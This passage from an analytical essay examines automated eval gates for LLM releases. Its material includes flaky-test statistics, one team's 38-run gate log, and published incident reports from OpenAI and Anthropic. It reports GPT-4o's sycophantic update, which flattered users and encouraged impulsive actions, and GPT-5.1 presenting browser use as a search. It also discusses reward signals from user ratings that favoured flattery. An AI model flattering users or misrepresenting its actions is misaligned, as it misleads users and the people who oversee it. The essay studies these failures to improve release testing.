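Daly and colleagues report that this dramatically reduced false alarms and caught smaller regressions. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021), a follow-up, also calls it a large improvement, though the company still struggled with the number of results and noise from the test machines. These are MongoDB's accounts of its own system, with no comparison group.

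The method also has a drawback for a release gate, because it needs several later results before it can confirm a change. Its verdicts were more reliable than immediate ones, but MongoDB usually got them three to five days after the change. A change point can even move or disappear as more data arrive. The Build Baron still reviewed the list, and often had to run extra tests to find out which of several code changes was responsible.

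Other companies can't assume that the method will work equally well for them. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on data from MongoDB, Oracle and SAP, after 14 experts had marked the apparent changes in 1,500 series. Accuracy varied considerably between the companies' systems. The best settings raised the methods' F1 scores by 28% on average. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes found. To find such settings, a team would need a history in which people had already marked the real changes. The experts usually agreed with one another, but not always.

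The shop could use the same idea alongside its gate by running the suite on the live version every night. If all 200 cases are equally reliable, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3 points, so a real 3-point drop is easy to miss. The difference between two seven-night averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the same drop would stand out, but the team would learn about it a week late.

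### Where the comparison with language models breaks

In ordinary software, randomness usually comes from a defect in the test or its surroundings, as with the Java tests that ran out of ports. Another of Lam and colleagues' tests failed whenever a server took more than 1.5 seconds to start, and the start time depended on which tests had run earlier. Neither failure meant that a user would get a wrong result. But sometimes the product's own code behaves randomly, and Listfield warns that in that case "ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug."

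With a language model, that exception becomes the normal case, because the randomness is part of what users receive. Suppose the shop runs one case 20 times, and the assistant gives the right deadline for returning damaged goods in 16 of them. A software team would call this test flaky. If the shop quarantines it or accepts a single pass in three attempts, the release passes the gate even though each customer asks only once and one in five gets the wrong deadline.

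Reruns suit ordinary software because a test of broken code usually fails every time, while a typical flaky test in Lam and colleagues' study failed less than 0.5% of the time. A harmful prompt edit may only make an eval case fail more often, and reruns hide that kind of fault.

It would be better to keep the case in the gate and compare failure rates. If the old prompt fails 4 of 20 runs and the new one fails 10, chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about 5% of the time. Google already has a tool that detects when a test becomes more or less flaky and looks for the code change responsible. According to Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures*, Firefox developers get regular counts for each intermittent test, such as 5 failures in 2,740 code submissions over a week.

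Some unstable evals have faulty tests, so the shop needs to find the source of the instability before deciding what to do. It can save the assistant's replies and grade them again. If the same reply passes once and fails once, the grader is at fault. If the order system timed out, the problem is in the test environment. Comparing the logs of a passing and a failing run, as Google's tool does with lines of code, can show where an agent's two runs first differed. Quarantine is reasonable while someone repairs a grader or a test database. If the replies are sometimes wrong, the case is correctly detecting the assistant's errors, and the team should fix the assistant or decide openly how many wrong answers it will accept.

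## A case study: one gate's record over 38 runs

Maiorano published a log of every run of an eval gate over four weeks, with the scores and decision for each run. The log is much smaller than the years of data that Google and Mozilla have published on ordinary software tests.

The gate checked an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, divided its work among eight specialised agents, and had no outside customers yet. Whenever a developer merged code into the main branch, a server ran the suite on the new build in a test environment, and the gate determined whether that build could proceed. The log covers 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases. The main suite grew from 59 cases to 133 as the team added questions from its own use of the assistant, past failures and deliberate attacks. Six diagnostic runs used smaller sets.

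### Thirty-six promotions and two rollbacks

The gate promotes a build only if it meets all five thresholds. It rejects, or "rolls back", a build if any score falls below 70% of its threshold. Any other build goes on hold for engineers to examine.

Over the four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any.

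| Measure | Needed for promotion | Rollback line | Worst score in 38 runs | Decisions that change without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% | 91.5% | 0 |
| Context kept | 90% | 63% | 100% | 0 |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | under 15 s | not stated | 14.6 s | 0 |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96% | 0 |
| Evidence cited | 80% | 56% | 50% | 2 |

Maiorano recalculated the decisions once without the safety measure and once without the evidence measure, a procedure called ablation. The other zeros in the last column follow from the log. The gate would have promoted all 38 builds without the evidence measure, and would have made the same 38 decisions with that measure alone as with all five.

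Maiorano's analysis defines a "severe failure" as a run that the full gate rolled back, so the full gate was bound to get a perfect score. A build with a serious fault that all five measures missed would count as sound. This circularity affects both the conclusion that evidence coverage was the main way to recognise a severe regression and the claim that promoted builds "showed no severe regression events in staging gate results". *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) avoids the problem in a study of gates on an agent's individual actions. It too removes gates one at a time, but it also checks each blocked action against a reference solution.

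The two rollbacks are still a good argument for scoring qualities separately. Task success was 100% in both runs, so a gate that scored only task completion would have missed the absent citations.

### Measures that never came into play

The 80% floor for completed tasks was far below the assistant's lowest score. It allowed 21 failures in 106 cases, and the worst run had nine. If the true pass rate was 93%, in the middle of the usual range, a score below 80% would be more than five standard deviations below the average. A build whose true rate had fallen to 85%, with about twice the usual number of failures, would still pass more than nine times in ten.

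Whether that was too loose depends on how much harm each kind of error does. There were no customers, so a false pass did little harm. A gate that compared each run with the previous one on the same suite, using the shop's 2-point margin, would have blocked two of the promoted builds. In one of them, task success fell 5.7 points, from 97.2% to 91.5%. The log doesn't show whether a fault or chance caused the drop.

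Response time came closest to blocking a promoted build. Maiorano attributes its rise to a larger and more complex suite, but size alone can't explain it. In the typical run with 83 cases, 95% of replies arrived within 14.3 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds in the typical run with 86. Either the questions had become harder or the assistant had become slower.

The context score was 100% in every run. Maiorano reasonably keeps the measure as a guard against future changes to the component that supplies context. But a broken check can also return 100% every time. In the published pseudocode, the context and evidence scores are both 100% when the suite contains no relevant cases. Treating missing results as failures, as Langfuse advises, would prevent that.

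The safety score changed only when the suite did. It was 97% in every run with 59 cases, 98% with 88 and 96% with 106, no matter how much the developers had changed the assistant between runs. These figures fit a pass rate over the whole suite, such as 57 of 59 and 102 of 106, and Maiorano mentions a separate recalculation that used only the adversarial cases. If the logged score included ordinary questions, each failure on an adversarial case lowered it less. For example, if 20 of the 106 cases were adversarial, a build that failed five of those 20 and passed everything else would still score 95.3%.

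A team that keeps a log can check whether each measure affects its release decisions by recalculating past decisions without that measure, and then with that measure alone. It needs both calculations because if two measures always fail together, removing either one changes nothing. Maiorano found such a pair, task success and helpfulness, whose scores rose and fell together in all 38 runs, and merged them. For a measure whose score has never changed, the team can introduce a fault that should trigger it, as Maiorano did when testing the LLM Readiness Harness.

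### How many answers lay behind the 50%

Maiorano doesn't say how many of the suite's 59 cases required evidence, so a score of 50% could mean one of two or ten of 20. With only two such cases, the possible scores were 0%, 50% and 100%, so a single missing citation would cause a rollback and the gate could never put a build on hold for weak evidence. An assistant that cites sources 90% of the time would miss exactly one of two in 18% of runs, but it would almost never miss ten of 20.

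Later scores suggest that the evidence percentages were based on few items. Two runs of 83 cases each scored 86% for evidence, and one run of 133 cases scored 90%. The smallest counts that give those percentages are 6 of 7 and 9 of 10. If those counts are right, one more missing citation in either 83-case run would have put the build on hold.

Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the rollbacks. The score was 50% twice in a row and then 100% for the next 31 runs, which looks like a real fault that somebody fixed. Both low scores may have come from the same fault, though, and a change to the cases or the grading could have produced the same pattern. Maiorano has published anonymised traces of the runs, which might allow someone to count the cases.

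### What outside graders thought of the answers

Maiorano also had two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accept or reject each of 60 answers without seeing the gate's grade. The gate's checks had passed 40 of these answers and failed the other 20.

The judge agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60 answers, or 63%. That overstates how well they matched, because two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

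kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The gate accepted 40 answers (67%) and the judge 44 (73%). If their choices were unrelated, both would accept about 49% of answers and both would reject about 9%, so they would agree on about 58% by chance. They actually agreed on 63.3%, so kappa is (0.633 − 0.578) ÷ (1 − 0.578), or 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

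| Grader | Accepted, of the 40 the gate passed | Accepted, of the 20 the gate failed | Kappa with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 31 | 13 | 0.13 |
| First person | 34 | 14 | 0.17 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 | 0.00 |

The counts for the two people follow from their published agreement rates and kappas. The second person accepted 90% of the answers in each group, so the gate's grade did not help predict whether that person would accept an answer.

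Maiorano argues that the gate and the judge catch different failures. Of the 20 answers the gate failed, 16 were too slow and four had gone to the wrong agent or had an error in extracting the measurements. The judge sees only the text, so it can't detect either problem, and it accepted nine of the slow answers and all four of the others. Maiorano's argument explains these 13 of the 22 disagreements well.

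In the other nine, the gate passed answers that the judge rejected because they were cut short, invented product features, gave a stock reply to a specific question or were in the wrong language. Customers would notice these faults. Leaving out the 16 slow answers doesn't improve the agreement. On the remaining 44, kappa is about −0.14, slightly worse than chance.

The judge may have been too strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. But one of the two people also rejected six of the 40 passed answers, and the other rejected four. Even four is 10%, while the log's average task success of 97.9% implies that only about 2% of answers failed. The sample was small and balanced across question types, so it doesn't give a reliable failure rate for the whole suite, but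 it does suggest that "task success" missed a fair number of bad answers.

All of these grades apply to single answers. Nobody outside the gate judged whether any of the 38 builds deserved its promotion or rollback.

### Do falling scores rule out overfitting?

Task success fell gradually over the four weeks, and a trend test gave a 0.4% probability of so steady a fall occurring by chance. Maiorano argues that this is evidence against overfitting, because scores should have held steady or risen as the suite grew if the team had been writing cases for the assistant to pass.

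This is partly true. The assistant failed several cases each time the team enlarged the suite, so the team wasn't just adding easy questions. The team also deliberately balanced everyday questions with attacks and with traps, such as questions about features that don't exist.

But the assistant could still have been overfitted to the cases its developers already knew. The number of failures follows from the published percentages:

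| Cases in suite | Cases added | Failures on first run | Failures on last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 86 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| 88 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 106 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 133 | 27 | 6 | 2 |

Failures jumped whenever new cases arrived and then fell as the developers worked on them. This pattern would appear whether the developers were tuning the assistant to the known cases or fixing one real weakness after another. For the shop's assistant, such a log wouldn't show whether a new instruction gave the return deadline only for shoes or for every product.

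Maiorano didn't report scores for old and new cases separately. If each expansion kept the old cases and all five failures in the first 86-case run were new, the assistant passed 81% of the new cases and 100% of the old ones. Under the same assumptions, it passed as few as 61% of the 18 cases that brought the suite to 106. But when the team added only two cases, the assistant failed four, so at least two of those failures were on old cases. They could be regressions or run-to-run noise.

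Maiorano acknowledges that the growing suite makes runs harder to compare, and that telling whether the tests got harder or the assistant got worse would take controlled experiments on a fixed set of tests.

### Data that would settle these questions

The simplest addition is a score for the original 59 cases in every later run. Exam designers do something similar by repeating some questions, known as anchor items, from one year's test to the next. They do this because, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, the same score on different questions can represent different levels of ability. A falling score on the original 59 cases would suggest that the assistant had got worse, while a steady score would suggest that the new cases were harder.

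Teams can collect this kind of record on a live product. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 runs of one 519-question benchmark on an analytics agent at Meta over 52 days, with a pass or fail for each question. A full run took about three hours, so She and Lin looked for smaller fixed sets of questions that could estimate the full score. A set of 200 questions, spread across the range of difficulty, was off by 1.4 points on average, and a set of 100 by about 2.7. A fixed subset can therefore track a large trend, but 100 questions would be too few to enforce a 2-point margin.

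To test for overfitting, the team could hide half of the new cases from developers at each expansion and compare the scores on the two halves. An anchor set wouldn't settle the question, because developers know those cases best. *AgentDevel* (2026) similarly keeps a separate test set out of release decisions until a single final evaluation. Its gate checks for cases that used to pass and now fail.

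Rerunning unchanged builds would show how much of the movement was noise and make comparisons of individual cases more trustworthy. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive versions of two language models, using ten answers per question to establish which questions had changed. A comparison based on one answer from each version missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

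Maiorano's gate was fast enough for reruns. The median run took about 407 seconds, and each added case took about 6 seconds. Five reruns of the 59-case suite would have taken around 20 minutes, and each run of the 133-case suite about 13 minutes. The log may contain some reruns, since it has 38 runs for just over 20 releases, but it doesn't record which build each run tested.

None of these scores would show whether the gate's decisions were right for users. The assistant hadn't launched, but staff were using it, so the team could have recorded how often staff reported a wrong or useless answer from each build. It could also have given a few people conversations from promoted and rejected builds to review, without saying which was which. The team would have needed to include the two rejected builds, because otherwise it would never have found a false block.

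## Incident reports: changes that passed their evals and were later reversed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of changes that passed their tests, reached customers and caused enough trouble that the companies reversed them. These accounts describe what happened to users after release, which Maiorano's log does not. People made the final release decisions, so the gates weren't fully automatic, but the accounts record which results could stop a release and which ones people could set aside.

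### GPT-4o and the missing eval

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe ChatGPT telling a user that their mocking proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

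The update was a retrained model, a bigger change than a prompt edit. OpenAI combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

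| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evals | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Evidence for the decision | Generally good |
| Safety evals | Mostly direct harms by malicious users | Could block | Among the best of the candidates |
| Hallucination and deception evals | Invented facts, misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress | Not published |
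| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Advice | Slightly "off", according to some testers |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Evidence for the decision | Good |

None of these checks included an eval for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy eval in 2022, so the problem could be measured.

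A sycophancy eval alone might not have stopped the release. If OpenAI had only tracked the results, as it mostly did with deception, a bad score would not have blocked the release. The eval would also have needed to be sensitive enough to detect the change. Adler, who used to work on safety research at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown.

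### A user test that rewarded flattery

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidates for the update. They picked a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tried them on some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor independent check because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. The tests therefore partly repeated a measure that training had already pushed up. Real users would normally be better evidence than offline evals, which OpenAI treats as a stand-in for usefulness. But people often like to hear that they are right, so choosing the most popular of several candidates would also tend to favour whichever one flattered users most. This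 reasoning is an inference from the two accounts, but it fits *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback in which OpenAI admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

A higher threshold on the A/B test wouldn't have helped. HH was the candidate most likely to clear it.

### Testers' doubts against good scores

The only warning came from people. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, partly because some were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a team can test a specific claim that the model flatters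 people, but would find it hard to act on a vague unease.

OpenAI launched an update with good scores despite subjective doubts about it, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, the software developer Willison (2025) considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

The testers' doubts are easier to judge in hindsight. Testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers raise doubts about 80% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 harmful ones and 27 harmless ones, so only 23% of the updates they doubted would be harmful. That is too low to justify cancelling every update they doubt, but it is more than twice the usual 10% risk, which could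 easily justify a few more days of testing.

OpenAI could have used those days to build an eval to test the doubt. For example, testers could have written 50 prompts describing bad plans, then asked people to compare the old and new models' replies without telling them which was which. The people deciding whether to launch would then have had a measurement of the disputed quality.

The problem became clear after the model's public release. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

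The rollback didn't completely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a March version, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A gate that compared HH only with GG would have measured the increase in sycophancy between them and missed any that GG had already added.

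### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

OpenAI has clearly kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

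OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a reasonable way to improve the model, but it makes the eval less independent if the same kind of grader produces both the reward and the eval score. The similar fall in sycophancy in live traffic is reassuring, unless the same grader measured that too.

It is less clear whether a bad sycophancy score would now block a launch, since the system card gives no limit for it. In the same card, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released the model anyway. It noted that another of its models had a similar score on threatening hate speech, and its researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

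OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model whose score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) fell from 0.967 to 0.933. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it didn't expect people to use the model for conversation. The 3.4-point drop means the failure rate doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. On a new eval of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so 27% isn't a typical success rate. OpenAI had released the previous version before this eval could affect the decision.

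OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evals that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI added them as part of tighter controls after a security incident and because of the model's hacking ability, so they aren't direct evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about personality.

OpenAI has also acted on what staff noticed. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins and gremlins heavily in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, without the drop in an eval score that often accompanies a fault. OpenAI traced the habit mainly to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company patched this mild fault by adding an instruction to suppress them.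 A search found no public account of OpenAI holding back an update because of testers' doubts alone.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained for weeks in March and April 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated changes, including the instruction to keep replies brief. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evals didn't reproduce the problems.

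**Lower default effort.** An effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it responds. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made Claude Code seem frozen. In its evals, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

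**A caching bug.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to why it made each edit. It also caches processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when the user is away. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to cut the cost of resuming a session after an hour's break by deleting old reasoning once. A bug made it delete old reasoning on every later turn too. The model had less and less record of its decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

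The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

From 16 to 20 April, the instruction to keep replies brief limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic measured the effect of each prompt line by removing lines and running the broader set of evals. One of those evals showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

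Anthropic doesn't say how many cases that eval had, or how many lines and evals it tried. If it ran 20 independent evals, each with a 5% chance of showing a false drop, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false drop for a single model. The chance that at least one eval showed a false drop for both models would be only about 5%, so the matching results are less likely to be a coincidence. But if Anthropic tested 40 lines this way, it should expect about two of them to produce matching false drops. Removing the line was still sensible, since longer replies are a much smaller problem than worse code.

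### Would a stricter threshold have helped?

| Change | Result before release | What went wrong | Would a stricter threshold on the same tests have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good evals and A/B tests | No eval covered sycophancy | No |
| Lower default effort | Slightly lower scores | Anthropic misjudged a known trade-off | Yes |
| Caching bug | Passed tests and reviews | No test exercised the rare condition that exposed it | No |
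| Length limit | No regressions reported | The suite was too narrow | Probably not |

Only the change to default effort had a reported drop that could have triggered a threshold. People had seen that drop and accepted it, so a block would have mattered only if it was hard to override. A gate that allowed no loss of intelligence would also stop many changes that make a product faster or cheaper, including some that users want. Asking a small group of users whether the shorter wait was worth the loss might have been a better check. The evals may also have understated the loss, but Anthropic hasn't published the scores.

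The length limit is less certain because "no regressions" could mean that scores stayed level or that any drop was too small to count. A gate on the broader suite would have needed a threshold tighter than 3% and enough cases to measure a drop that small. By the earlier estimate, measuring a 3-point drop from 90% takes about 1,400 cases per version, so checking a 40-line prompt one line at a time would take about 57,000 graded answers.

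A larger eval suite wouldn't necessarily have found the caching bug either. The missing test would move the clock forward an hour, continue the session for several turns, and check which reasoning the program sends to the model. Since this checks ordinary code, the result shouldn't vary much from run to run. The test would have to use the same build and settings that customers use, because an experiment running on the test machine could hide the fault.

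Anthropic's new controls address several of these causes. The company will run a broad eval suite on every prompt change, use waiting periods and gradual rollouts, and keep testing the effect of individual prompt lines. More of its staff will use the public build, which should expose faults that don't appear in internal versions. It also limits instructions written for one model to that model.

Line-by-line ablation can miss a harm that two lines both cause. Testing changes only in isolation can also miss harm, because several changes that look good separately can do harm together, as they did in the GPT-4o update. So a team needs to test the complete candidate as well as its parts.

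Gradual rollouts depend on someone measuring the right thing while few users are exposed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. A team could track this kind of shift during a rollout without an answer key, though Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

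### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to look for faults that no one has written an eval for. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then estimate how often known faults occur, and a separate audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.

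OpenAI tested a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 models. For 20 known kinds of bad behaviour, the predicted rate was typically off by a factor of 1.5, which would mean, for example, predicting 15 cases in 100,000 when the true figure was 10. When a behaviour became much more or less common after release, the method predicted the direction of the change better than the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for launch decisions. In a retrospective test, an audit using the method would also have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

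A replay like this might well have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which was common enough for users to notice within days, but only if someone had asked the grader or auditor to look for it. The method can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it mostly tests single replies. It would probably have missed the caching bug, which was in Claude Code's own software and built up over several turns.

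### Reports of good blocks are rare

Reports of a gate stopping a harmful change are much harder to find. Besides Maiorano's two rollbacks, one example comes from Ghazali (2026), an engineer who takes consulting work. His team's evals caught a prompt edit that broke JSON output in 12% of cases. He says a person reading the edit wouldn't have noticed the problem, and he recommends that other teams start by writing 40 cases. With 40 independent cases, a fault that breaks 12% of outputs will cause at least one failure 99% of the time, so even a suite that small should catch it if the format was almost always right before the edit.

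This is a believable example of an easy catch, but it is a short anecdote from someone who sells this kind of work. No one can check his prediction that the support team would have discovered the fault three weeks later.

Complaints don't always trace back to one bad change. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated whether its coding agent had got worse. The team found smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault that explained a steady decline. A gate that checks one change at a time could let each of those problems and shifts through.

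### Why incident reports make gates look worse

Companies write incident reports when a failure reaches users and attracts attention. They have little reason to write about a harmful change that a gate blocked, and even less about a harmless change that it delayed for a day. Nearly all the published cases are therefore harmful changes that the gate let through.

A company whose gate catches 80% of harmful changes can publish the same number of incident reports as a company with no gate. Suppose the first company makes 200 changes a year, 20 of them harmful. Its gate blocks 16 of the harmful ones, and the company publishes a report on each of the four that get through. The second company releases 20 harmful changes, but users notice only four, so it also publishes four reports. The reports also wouldn't show whether the first company's gate had blocked 5 harmless changes or 100.

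The record of false passes is incomplete too. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly because anyone could see it in an ordinary chat. Anthropic found the 3% drop from its length limit while investigating other complaints, and without those complaints the limit might have stayed in the prompt much longer. Small losses like this probably go unreported more often than large ones, and they are the hardest for a gate to detect.

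Companies also choose what to include in their incident reports. OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of how clearly testers had identified sycophancy, and readers learned of the difference only because journalists interviewed the staff. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many cases its suites contained or what thresholds it used. The usual remedy in these reports is to add an eval for whatever went wrong, so companies' choices about what to include also affect which evals they add.

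The incident reports omit the number of changes that passed the same checks without causing harm. OpenAI comes closest to providing it, mentioning five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It reversed one, but that doesn't give a false-pass rate of one in five, because the version it restored was also sycophantic.
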